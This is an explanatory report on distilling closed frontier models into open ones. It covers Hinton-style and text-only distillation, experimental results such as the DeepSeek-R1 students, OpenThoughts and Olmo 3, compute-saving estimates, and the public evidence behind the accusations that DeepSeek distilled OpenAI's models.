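# Blocking distillation from closed frontier models as a way to slow open models

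## What is distillation, and why might blocking it slow open models?

Distillation means training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the "teacher"). AI companies routinely do this with their own models. For example, Google made its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to AI policy researcher Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The practice becomes contentious when a company distills a competitor's model.

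That can happen because companies release models in two different ways. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. Parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are closed. Outsiders use them through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets other software send questions to the model and receive answers. An open model, short for open-weight model, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open models. It is technically possible for the developer of an open model to buy answers from a closed one and train on them.

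Providers' terms of service forbid distillation, at least where the aim is a competing product. Distillation that breaks a provider's terms or access rules is unauthorised. The companies often call this a "distillation attack". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the large closed developers, distinguishes "adversarial" from authorised distillation. Neither kind gives the distiller the teacher's parameters. Toner explained that stealing a model outright requires the file of weights, which for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Distillation can instead let a developer speed up or skip some phases of training its own model.

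### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The term "distillation" comes from a narrower technique. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that needed less computation to run. Their networks were classifiers. Given an image, a classifier computes a score for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, but Hinton and his co-authors saw that the probabilities of the wrong labels also carry information. A good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and the difference reflects what the network has learned about how things resemble each other.

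These small probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training, so the method first inflates them. If the network's score for label *i* is $z_i$, its probability at "temperature" $T$ is

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the usual formula. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and at $T = 5$ they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the second and third probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

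The student then trains on a weighted sum of two losses. Writing $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2 \Big(-\sum_i q_i^{(T)} \log p_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-\alpha)\Big(-\log p_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

The first term is smallest when the student's whole distribution equals the teacher's. The second is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Hinton and his colleagues got their best results when the second term had a much smaller weight than the first. Multiplying the first term by $T^2$ keeps the two in balance, because raising the temperature shrinks the training signal from the first term by roughly that factor.

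On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network's ordinary training included none of the large one's safeguards against overfitting. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, and after they corrected a single setting for that digit, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, such as 2s to which the teacher assigned a small probability of being a 3.

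### Learning from text alone

A language model is also a kind of classifier. It generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. So Hinton's loss can apply at every position in a text.

Suppose the teacher is writing a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. At the point where the function computes its result, the teacher might assign 70% probability to a token that begins a solution by sorting the list, 20% to one that begins by finding the maximum and removing it, and the rest to thousands of other tokens. A student trained on these probabilities learns that there are two good approaches and roughly how they compare, while a student trained only on the finished text learns just that the teacher sorted the list this time.

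In the second case the mathematics collapses, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows. The teacher's distribution shrinks to a single token with all the weight on it, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token the teacher wrote at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the teacher wrote before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, that is, training a model to reproduce example answers. The examples happen to come from another model instead of a person.

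In the first careful test, student models learned well from a teacher's text without its word-by-word probabilities. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared the two approaches in machine translation. In the text-only method, a trained teacher translated every sentence in the training set, and the student was trained on the teacher's best-scoring translations as though they were the originals. Each translation captured only a small part of the teacher's output distribution, on average about 1.3% of the total probability in one language pair. Yet the students that learned from text did better than those that matched probabilities on English to German, and about as well on Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. These were small translation systems, and the result does not automatically carry over to a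 general-purpose model.

Developers distilling a closed model usually have to train on its text because they can't get its full token probabilities. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, offers probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position and warns that support varies for reasoning models. Twenty would still be useful, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even developers with full access to a teacher may store only the top few scores to save space. But a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message rejecting such requests for reasoning models. Anthropic's documentation for the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists requests for these probabilities as "ignored" and the field for them as "always empty". Even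 when a provider supplies probabilities, the standard methods for matching distributions assume that teacher and student share a vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, and models from different companies often split text into tokens differently.

When people now say that an open developer has distilled Claude or GPT, they nearly always use the word in its looser sense, meaning that the developer collected text the closed model wrote and trained on it. *SODA* (2026) proposes a more elaborate method for the same situation, but still treats plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the standard approach. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be the better name, and that such data may be the most useful everyday tool a model developer has.

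### Where a teacher fits into training

Developers build a language model in stages, and a teacher's text is useful at some more than at others.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, trillions of words from the internet and elsewhere. The model learns to predict the next token, and in doing so picks up language, facts and a good deal of code. Mid-training follows, on a smaller and more specialised mixture of data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents, without losing the general ones. Post-training comes last, and its datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). It includes supervised fine-tuning, which uses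 examples to teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts.

The teacher contributes most directly to supervised fine-tuning, where the simplest thing it can supply is answers. In the coding example, the developer sends the task to the closed model, receives a working function, and adds the pair to a dataset. By training on many thousands of these pairs, the student learns to produce similar functions. These datasets can be large. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert says a developer could build a dataset of that kind from a teacher's outputs.

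A teacher can also supply its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. For the same task, the trace might read: "The list could contain the largest number twice. Sorting and taking the second item would then give the wrong result, so I should remove duplicates first. Then I need to decide what to do when only one number is left." A student trained on the function alone has to guess why it removes duplicates. The trace explains why, so a student trained on it may check for a similar problem in the next task. Traces are also useful before fine-tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model whose mid-training data was restricted to examples with explicit reasoning, drawn from public collections. Most closed providers now hide their models' traces or show only a summary, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped displaying Gemini's because it feared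 distillation.

The remaining use is grading, during reinforcement learning. In this stage the student might write eight versions of the function, and training then makes the better versions more likely. The student has to write them itself because it learns from its own choices and mistakes, and Lambert points out that generating these attempts accounts for most of the computation in this stage. For a task as simple as finding the second-largest number, an automatic test can score all eight, and the student needs no teacher. But such tests can't measure many qualities, such as whether the code is readable or the accompanying explanation makes sense. For these, a developer can give a closed model the attempts and a list of criteria, and use its scores as the reward.

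All three uses appear in the legal scholar Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) and in the accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to collect reasoning across many kinds of task and to grade answers against set criteria. The grading would have made Claude the reward model, the part of reinforcement learning that assigns the scores. Lambert doubts that those grades fed a live training run, because the requests came through so many scattered accounts, and thinks the requests were an experiment.

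### The case for a brake

A firm that keeps its model closed can raise the price, change how the model behaves, turn away a customer or a whole country, or retire the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and neither the developer nor a rival firm can recall it. Some people therefore see strong open models as a check on the leading firms, since customers and governments can use them instead. Sokhansanj argues similarly that distillation, when developers do it safely and lawfully, can help keep a few companies with the most computing power and user data from dominating AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes nearly the opposite view (CNAS, 2026). It argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil lets them "lock in gains" at a time when AI is close to speeding up AI research.

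Whichever side is right about open models, there is a prior question of whether blocking distillation would slow them at all. The best open models trail the best publicly available closed ones by some distance, the open-closed gap, which people measure in benchmark points or in months. The argument for a brake is that closed models' answers help to keep this gap small, so that cutting off the supply would let it grow. For that to work, four claims must all hold:

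1. **Open developers use closed models' answers.** The developers that count here are the ones at the front of the open field. Heavy use by hobbyists or small laboratories would leave the gap where it is.

2. **They gain much from them.** A large volume of collected answers does not establish this, since some answers teach a student nothing it could not already do.

3. **Someone can close the channel.** The distiller wants the same product as the paying customer, namely good answers, so a provider has to tell the two apart or else make its answers worse as training data without making them worse to read.

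4. **Nothing replaces it.** An open developer that loses access to Claude or GPT might turn to other open models, to its own stronger models, to human experts or to automatic tests.

The second and fourth claims are easy to confuse. A student model may improve a great deal by training on a closed model's answers, yet lose very little when those answers are blocked if the next-best source is almost as good. How much blocking slows open models depends on the difference between the two sources, which is harder to measure than the student's improvement over having no teacher.

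Lambert thinks distillation brings the largest and quickest gains in areas where a lab has not yet built a full training pipeline. If so, blocking distillation could slow a newcomer much more than an established developer with its own data and reinforcement learning.

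## How much does a model gain from training on a stronger model's answers?

In controlled experiments, training on a stronger model's answers has done anything from lowering the student model's test scores to raising them by more than 50 percentage points. The effect depends mostly on how good the student already is, whether the teacher's text includes its reasoning, and which ability the test measures. Most of the experiments with large gains used open teachers, whose reasoning researchers can read in full, so they are only indirect evidence of what a developer gains from closed models such as Claude or GPT.

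### Style without knowledge

The first attempts to copy ChatGPT appeared to succeed. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned Meta's open model LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, and the developers of one such model, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers from public collections and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of them. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged the imitating model's answer to be at least as good about 70% of the time.

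On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time before the training, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself gave a list again 83% of the time when asked a second time. Workers who didn't check the facts found confident, well-organised answers persuasive.

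Gudibande and colleagues also trained the same LLaMA on a narrower dataset, made up only of 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. Its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT.

They thought this was because a model acquires most of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it to use what it already has. They concluded that open developers should work on better base models (models that have been pretrained but not fine-tuned) instead of imitating closed ones. But they also thought imitation was useful for a developer who already had a strong base model, and within two years several open developers had one.

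### What long reasoning changed

The teacher models had also changed. The answers in the 2023 data were mostly short, but in September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. A base model that has already learned the relevant mathematics can learn from long worked solutions how to check its results, find mistakes and backtrack. But checking will not supply a fact, such as a date, that the model never learned.

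*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), published about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, reports two experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace, but the team could still collect long worked solutions from the model. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on ordinary solutions that a smaller OpenAI model had rewritten in more detail, and then on tens of thousands of o1's solutions. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The early version of o1 that OpenAI had released, o1-preview, solved 12, and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. On MATH-500, an easier set, the fine-tuned model scored 87.2%, o1-preview 85.5% and o1-mini 90.0%.

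This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The student beat o1-preview on the AIME by a single problem. Huang and colleagues also gave no score for the student before it was trained on o1's solutions, and it was already one of the best open mathematics models, so we can't tell how much of its performance came from that training.

The second experiment did compare a model before and after training. The team selected about 5,000 of o1's mathematical solutions, added Chinese translations, and trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples. They then tested it on subjects other than mathematics.

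| What the test measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended planning questions (Auto-J) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended planning questions (LIMA) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting a false premise (ChineseFactEval) | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Facts, in English (SimpleQA) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Facts, in Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA) | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Facts, in Chinese (ChineseFactEval) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety (Flames) | 91.0 | 92.5 |
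| Safety (DiaSafety) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Safety (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The planning scores come from three experts who rated answers to only 100 questions, and the experts may have favored longer, more structured answers, as the crowd workers did in 2023. Factual accuracy didn't improve on any of the three tests, partly because the retrained model sometimes wrote as if it had used a search engine and made up the results. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, cites this experiment as an example of how Chinese developers turn American models' output into reusable training data. It adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, which is consistent with these scores.

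### The DeepSeek-R1 students

Much better evidence came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, and six smaller models trained on its answers. To make the smaller models, Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. They did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models, though they expected it would have raised the scores substantially. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems.

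| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
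| GPT-4o (no distillation from R1) | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest Qwen student came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME and nine on GPQA with less than a twentieth of its parameters. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference in size, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. Scores on the harder tests drop quickly for students with fewer than 14 billion parameters. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a leading closed model of 2024 that doesn't write long reasoning, but scored 16 points lower on GPQA. Its GPQA score of 33.8% was less than nine points better than guessing, since each question has four options.

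How well a student performs depends on which model it starts from as well as on its size. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on the AIME, almost the same as the Qwen student with 14 billion. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that a student can't get far beyond what its pretraining prepared it for.

Better data can still raise a small student's scores. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and answers for distillation, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the student. As the dataset grew from 17,000 examples to 114,000, then 1 million and 1.2 million, the student's AIME score rose from 14.3% to 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0%. The recipe also improved between versions, so quantity explains only part of the gain. The student trained on the last dataset averaged 55.3% over twelve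 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student and 24.0% for the model before distillation.

### Narrow gains and broad ones

The R1 table has no scores for the students before distillation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide a useful substitute in *Olmo 3*, the report on the open model that Lambert worked on. For comparison with their own model, they tested both the 32-billion-parameter R1 student and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own finished version of a model of the same size and family. Their AIME score differs slightly from DeepSeek's because they used different test settings.

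| What the test measures | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 24.1 | 69.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v3) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| General academic knowledge (MMLU) | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects (PopQA) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 78.7 |
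| Following unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The first row alone overstates how much the model gained from R1's answers. Training on them greatly improved its mathematics, logic and programming, but its knowledge hardly changed, and it became worse at following instructions and much worse at ordinary conversation. Some of the losses arose because DeepSeek stopped after a single round of fine-tuning, whereas Alibaba had trained its version for conversation. A developer who wanted a finished product would need further training to repair them, because R1's answers alone were not enough.

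### From benchmark scores to computing power

The computing power that distillation saves a developer is the more useful measure for the gap between open and closed models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most explicit attempt to estimate it. The paper examines whether a company with a tenth of a leading firm's computing power can keep up by using that power more efficiently. A technique helps the smaller company keep up only if it benefits that company more than the leader. In Epoch AI's view, better algorithms and hiring mostly don't meet this condition, because both companies benefit from them. Training on the leader's outputs comes closest to meeting it.

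The estimate starts with the R1 students, and with how much pretraining a model would otherwise need to reach the same scores. On GPQA, distillation seemed to save several times the pretraining compute. On MATH it seemed to save a factor of hundreds or more. Simple arithmetic shows how two tests of the same students can disagree so widely. Suppose a benchmark score normally rises by $b$ points each time a developer spends ten times more on pretraining, and distillation adds $g$ points. The distillation is then worth a compute multiplier of

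$$10^{\,g/b}$$

If distillation adds 20 points on a test, it is worth a factor of about 3 when $b$ is 40 and a factor of 100 when $b$ is 10. The largest apparent savings therefore come from tests where more pretraining helps little and worked examples help a lot, such as competition-style mathematics. On a test of factual recall, where the R1 student gained nothing, the formula gives no saving. A company that wants a generally capable model needs all of these abilities, so the saving on the test where distillation helps most overstates the company's overall saving.

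Epoch AI therefore looked for cases where a model kept most of its performance across many tests. One was Olmo 3, which used about six times fewer training tokens than the best open models of its size. For models of equal size, pretraining compute is roughly proportional to tokens, so Olmo 3 used about six times less of it. Epoch AI calls this saving an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because careful data selection and reinforcement learning were also part of the Olmo recipe.

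Even a factor of six probably overstates the reduction in tokens. Epoch AI writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrowed the gap to them. Olmo's strongest version scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the 2025 AIME (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%), so training on six times fewer tokens did not give equal performance on every benchmark. Olmo's reasoning traces came from R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both open models, so the reduction did not require a closed model's reasoning.

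The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI thinks may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do worse on some tests, particularly of factual recall, and OpenAI, unlike outside developers, has full access to the models it distills from.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from these cases that distillation can save a developer several-fold in compute on a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The R1 evidence is more relevant to closed models than Epoch AI realised. Epoch AI writes in a footnote that the R1 students learned from R1's token probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on text, which requires only API access.

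Some studies report much larger savings, but for a smaller part of the work. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba produced its small models by distilling its large ones, which took a tenth of the computing time of its full four-stage post-training. Alibaba used the large models' token probabilities, and the saving applies only to post-training. For Olmo 3, pretraining and the stages just after it took about 47 of the project's 56 days, and post-training took about 9. A tenfold saving on post-training would have shortened the project by about 8 days.

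### Distillation and reinforcement learning

A developer who can't copy a teacher's reasoning can instead train the student to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy only on R1's worked answers and the other, with no teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

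| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 only | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test and needed far less computation. Guo and colleagues also concluded, though people quote this less often, that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, higher than any of the models trained on R1's answers.

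*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for smaller models. On base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning beat distillation in every case but one. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often wrote Python code in its solutions and made up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior because the model got most of its correct answers that way, while distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code. Together with DeepSeek's result, this means that the better method depends on the base model and on how well each method's training is done. The paper also tested distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had not tried, and found that it did better than either method alone.

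### Starting off a new skill

Lambert thinks leading open developers use a similar combination. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* (2026), an August note, answers a claim by the technology analyst Ben Thompson that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is increasingly important. Lambert places it earlier, in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, where a teacher's reasoning gives the student its first examples of a new kind of task. For example, an open developer could collect physics problems, get a closed model's solutions, and fine-tune on them to improve on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. The developer would still have much to do, including generating and filtering more data and running extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that as developers spend more on these later steps, the teacher accounts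 for a smaller share of the final performance.

The first half of this argument has a simple mathematical basis. In the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used, training strengthens those attempts at a problem that score above their group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

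$$1-(1-p)^k$$

DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If training on a teacher's examples raises its success rate to 15%, that chance rises to about 93%.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) observed something very similar in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer such as repairing faulty software. The teacher was GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

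| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average on three agent benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6 |
| Light fine-tuning on the teacher's work | 15.1 |
| Fuller fine-tuning on the teacher's work | 15.9 |
| Light fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 21.7 |

Reinforcement learning added 6.6 points to the score of the model trained on the teacher's answers, but less than one point to the score of the model that hadn't been. Some of the benefit of the teacher's answers probably came from teaching Qwen3-8B to operate the command-line software that the tests required, which it had used badly before. In a wider comparison over seven benchmarks, training on 10,000 teacher examples followed by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks gave an average score of 27.9, while training on 100,000 teacher examples without reinforcement learning gave 27.4. A developer with good reinforcement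 learning may therefore need far fewer of a teacher's answers.

These results support Lambert's point about the teacher's role in getting a model started, but they complicate the claim that the teacher's share is shrinking. About 12 of the 19 points that the small model gained on the first three benchmarks came from the teacher's examples. The remaining points also depended on those examples, because reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing without them, so a teacher can be hard to do without even when its direct contribution is small. R1-Zero shows that a large, strong base model can improve without a teacher's solutions, at least where a program can check the answers. This dependence is therefore probably greatest for small models and unfamiliar tasks.

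Ettinger and colleagues published Olmo 3's scores after each stage of training, which gives a closer view of how much each stage contributed. After fine-tuning on its teachers' traces, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME. A round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and 750 steps of reinforcement learning raised this to 72.5%, and continuing to 2,300 steps raised it to 78.1%. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows unfamiliar instructions, the same stages raised the score from 37.0% to 47.6% and then 68.1%. The later training contributed more as the developers extended it, as Lambert says, but in mathematics the model reached most of its final score through fine-tuning. Nobody has published such a breakdown for a leading open model, so the claim that teachers' answers account for a shrinking share of those models' performance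 rests on Lambert's judgement as a practitioner.

### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

Experiments suggest that the strongest model is not always the best teacher, so an open developer who loses access to the best closed model may be able to replace it. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a much smaller model that scored lower on most of their benchmarks. R1 was ahead by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet models trained on QwQ's answers scored higher on average, by 1.9 points when the researchers varied the teacher for programming questions and by 2.6 when they varied it for mathematics.

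In the agent experiments, Raoof and colleagues had five teacher models, one of them closed, carry out the same kinds of task. They collected 10,000 examples from each teacher and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

| Teacher | Access | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 33.3 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
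| GLM-5 | open | 33.0 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | open | 28.0 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | open | 26.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | closed | 21.7 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the tasks but the worst teacher by a clear margin. One plausible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. Lambert thinks a closed model's answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning. Open models may also be easier to use as teachers, Lambert suggests, because developers can modify and experiment with them. Lambert says both OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest models as teachers.

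In experiments by Raoof and colleagues, the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher. When they kept the teacher fixed and compared 95 sources of tasks, the student's score on software repair varied by about 30 points, compared with 12 points between the best and worst teachers. Training on their final dataset of 100,000 examples, all from the open model GLM-4.7, raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. Five of those benchmarks were not used to design the dataset, and the gains on them ranged from 3.5 points on a programming test to 41 on a test of work with medical records.

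The teacher comparison is the closest published research has come to measuring what a closed teacher adds over the next-best source, and the student did worse with the closed teacher. But the comparison covers only one closed model, one small student and one family of tasks. A developer who obtained a closed model's full reasoning, or who needed help in a field where no open model is competent, could see a very different result.

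## How strong is the evidence that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's models?

DeepSeek accepts that its base model probably learned from some text that OpenAI's models wrote, because the web contains so much of it. OpenAI and three US government agencies say that DeepSeek also collected such text deliberately. They are probably right, but they have kept most of their evidence private. There is little public evidence for a third claim, that R1 learned to reason from OpenAI's o1.

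DeepSeek's critics often treat these claims as one. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1, and added that DeepSeek described using external data in its own paper. But DeepSeek doesn't say in the R1 paper that this data came from OpenAI. The claims need separate evidence, because a company could collect millions of answers and use them for a different model. A model could also learn from a lot of ChatGPT's text without anyone at the company having asked ChatGPT a question.

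### From suspicious traffic to a formal accusation

Just Security recounts that in autumn 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The public learned of this only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Later that month, a Bloomberg story quoted by 404 Media reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained the data without authorisation. Its anonymous sources said only that the activity "could" break OpenAI's terms.

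Heavy API traffic could come from either distillation or benchmarking. DeepSeek publishes comparisons of its models with OpenAI's, and running thousands of benchmark questions through an API also produces a lot of text. Microsoft may have been able to tell which it was from the content of the requests, but it has not published them.

OpenAI first made the allegation publicly in January 2025, when it said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have" inappropriately distilled its models. It declined to give details when Fortune (2025) asked about its evidence. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not say what the evidence was.

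In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation. The report included a statement from OpenAI that was more specific than anything the company had said before. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had also used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee relied largely on OpenAI's word on this point, so its conclusion adds little independent evidence.

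### What OpenAI told Congress in 2026

OpenAI wrote to the same committee on 12 February 2026. It released the letter publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. In the letter, quoted in a Reuters story in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", including by going through third parties that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation".

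These are direct accusations, much stronger than the previous year's "may have." But the sentence about code refers to "US AI models" in general, and neither sentence identifies a DeepSeek model trained on the outputs. Bloomberg's account of the letter, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, describes efforts to train the next generation of R1. The letter is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek made the R1 released in January 2025.

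In part of the letter, OpenAI also infers purpose from how people use its models. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors through distillation. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the same use may also help someone testing a model or doing academic research.

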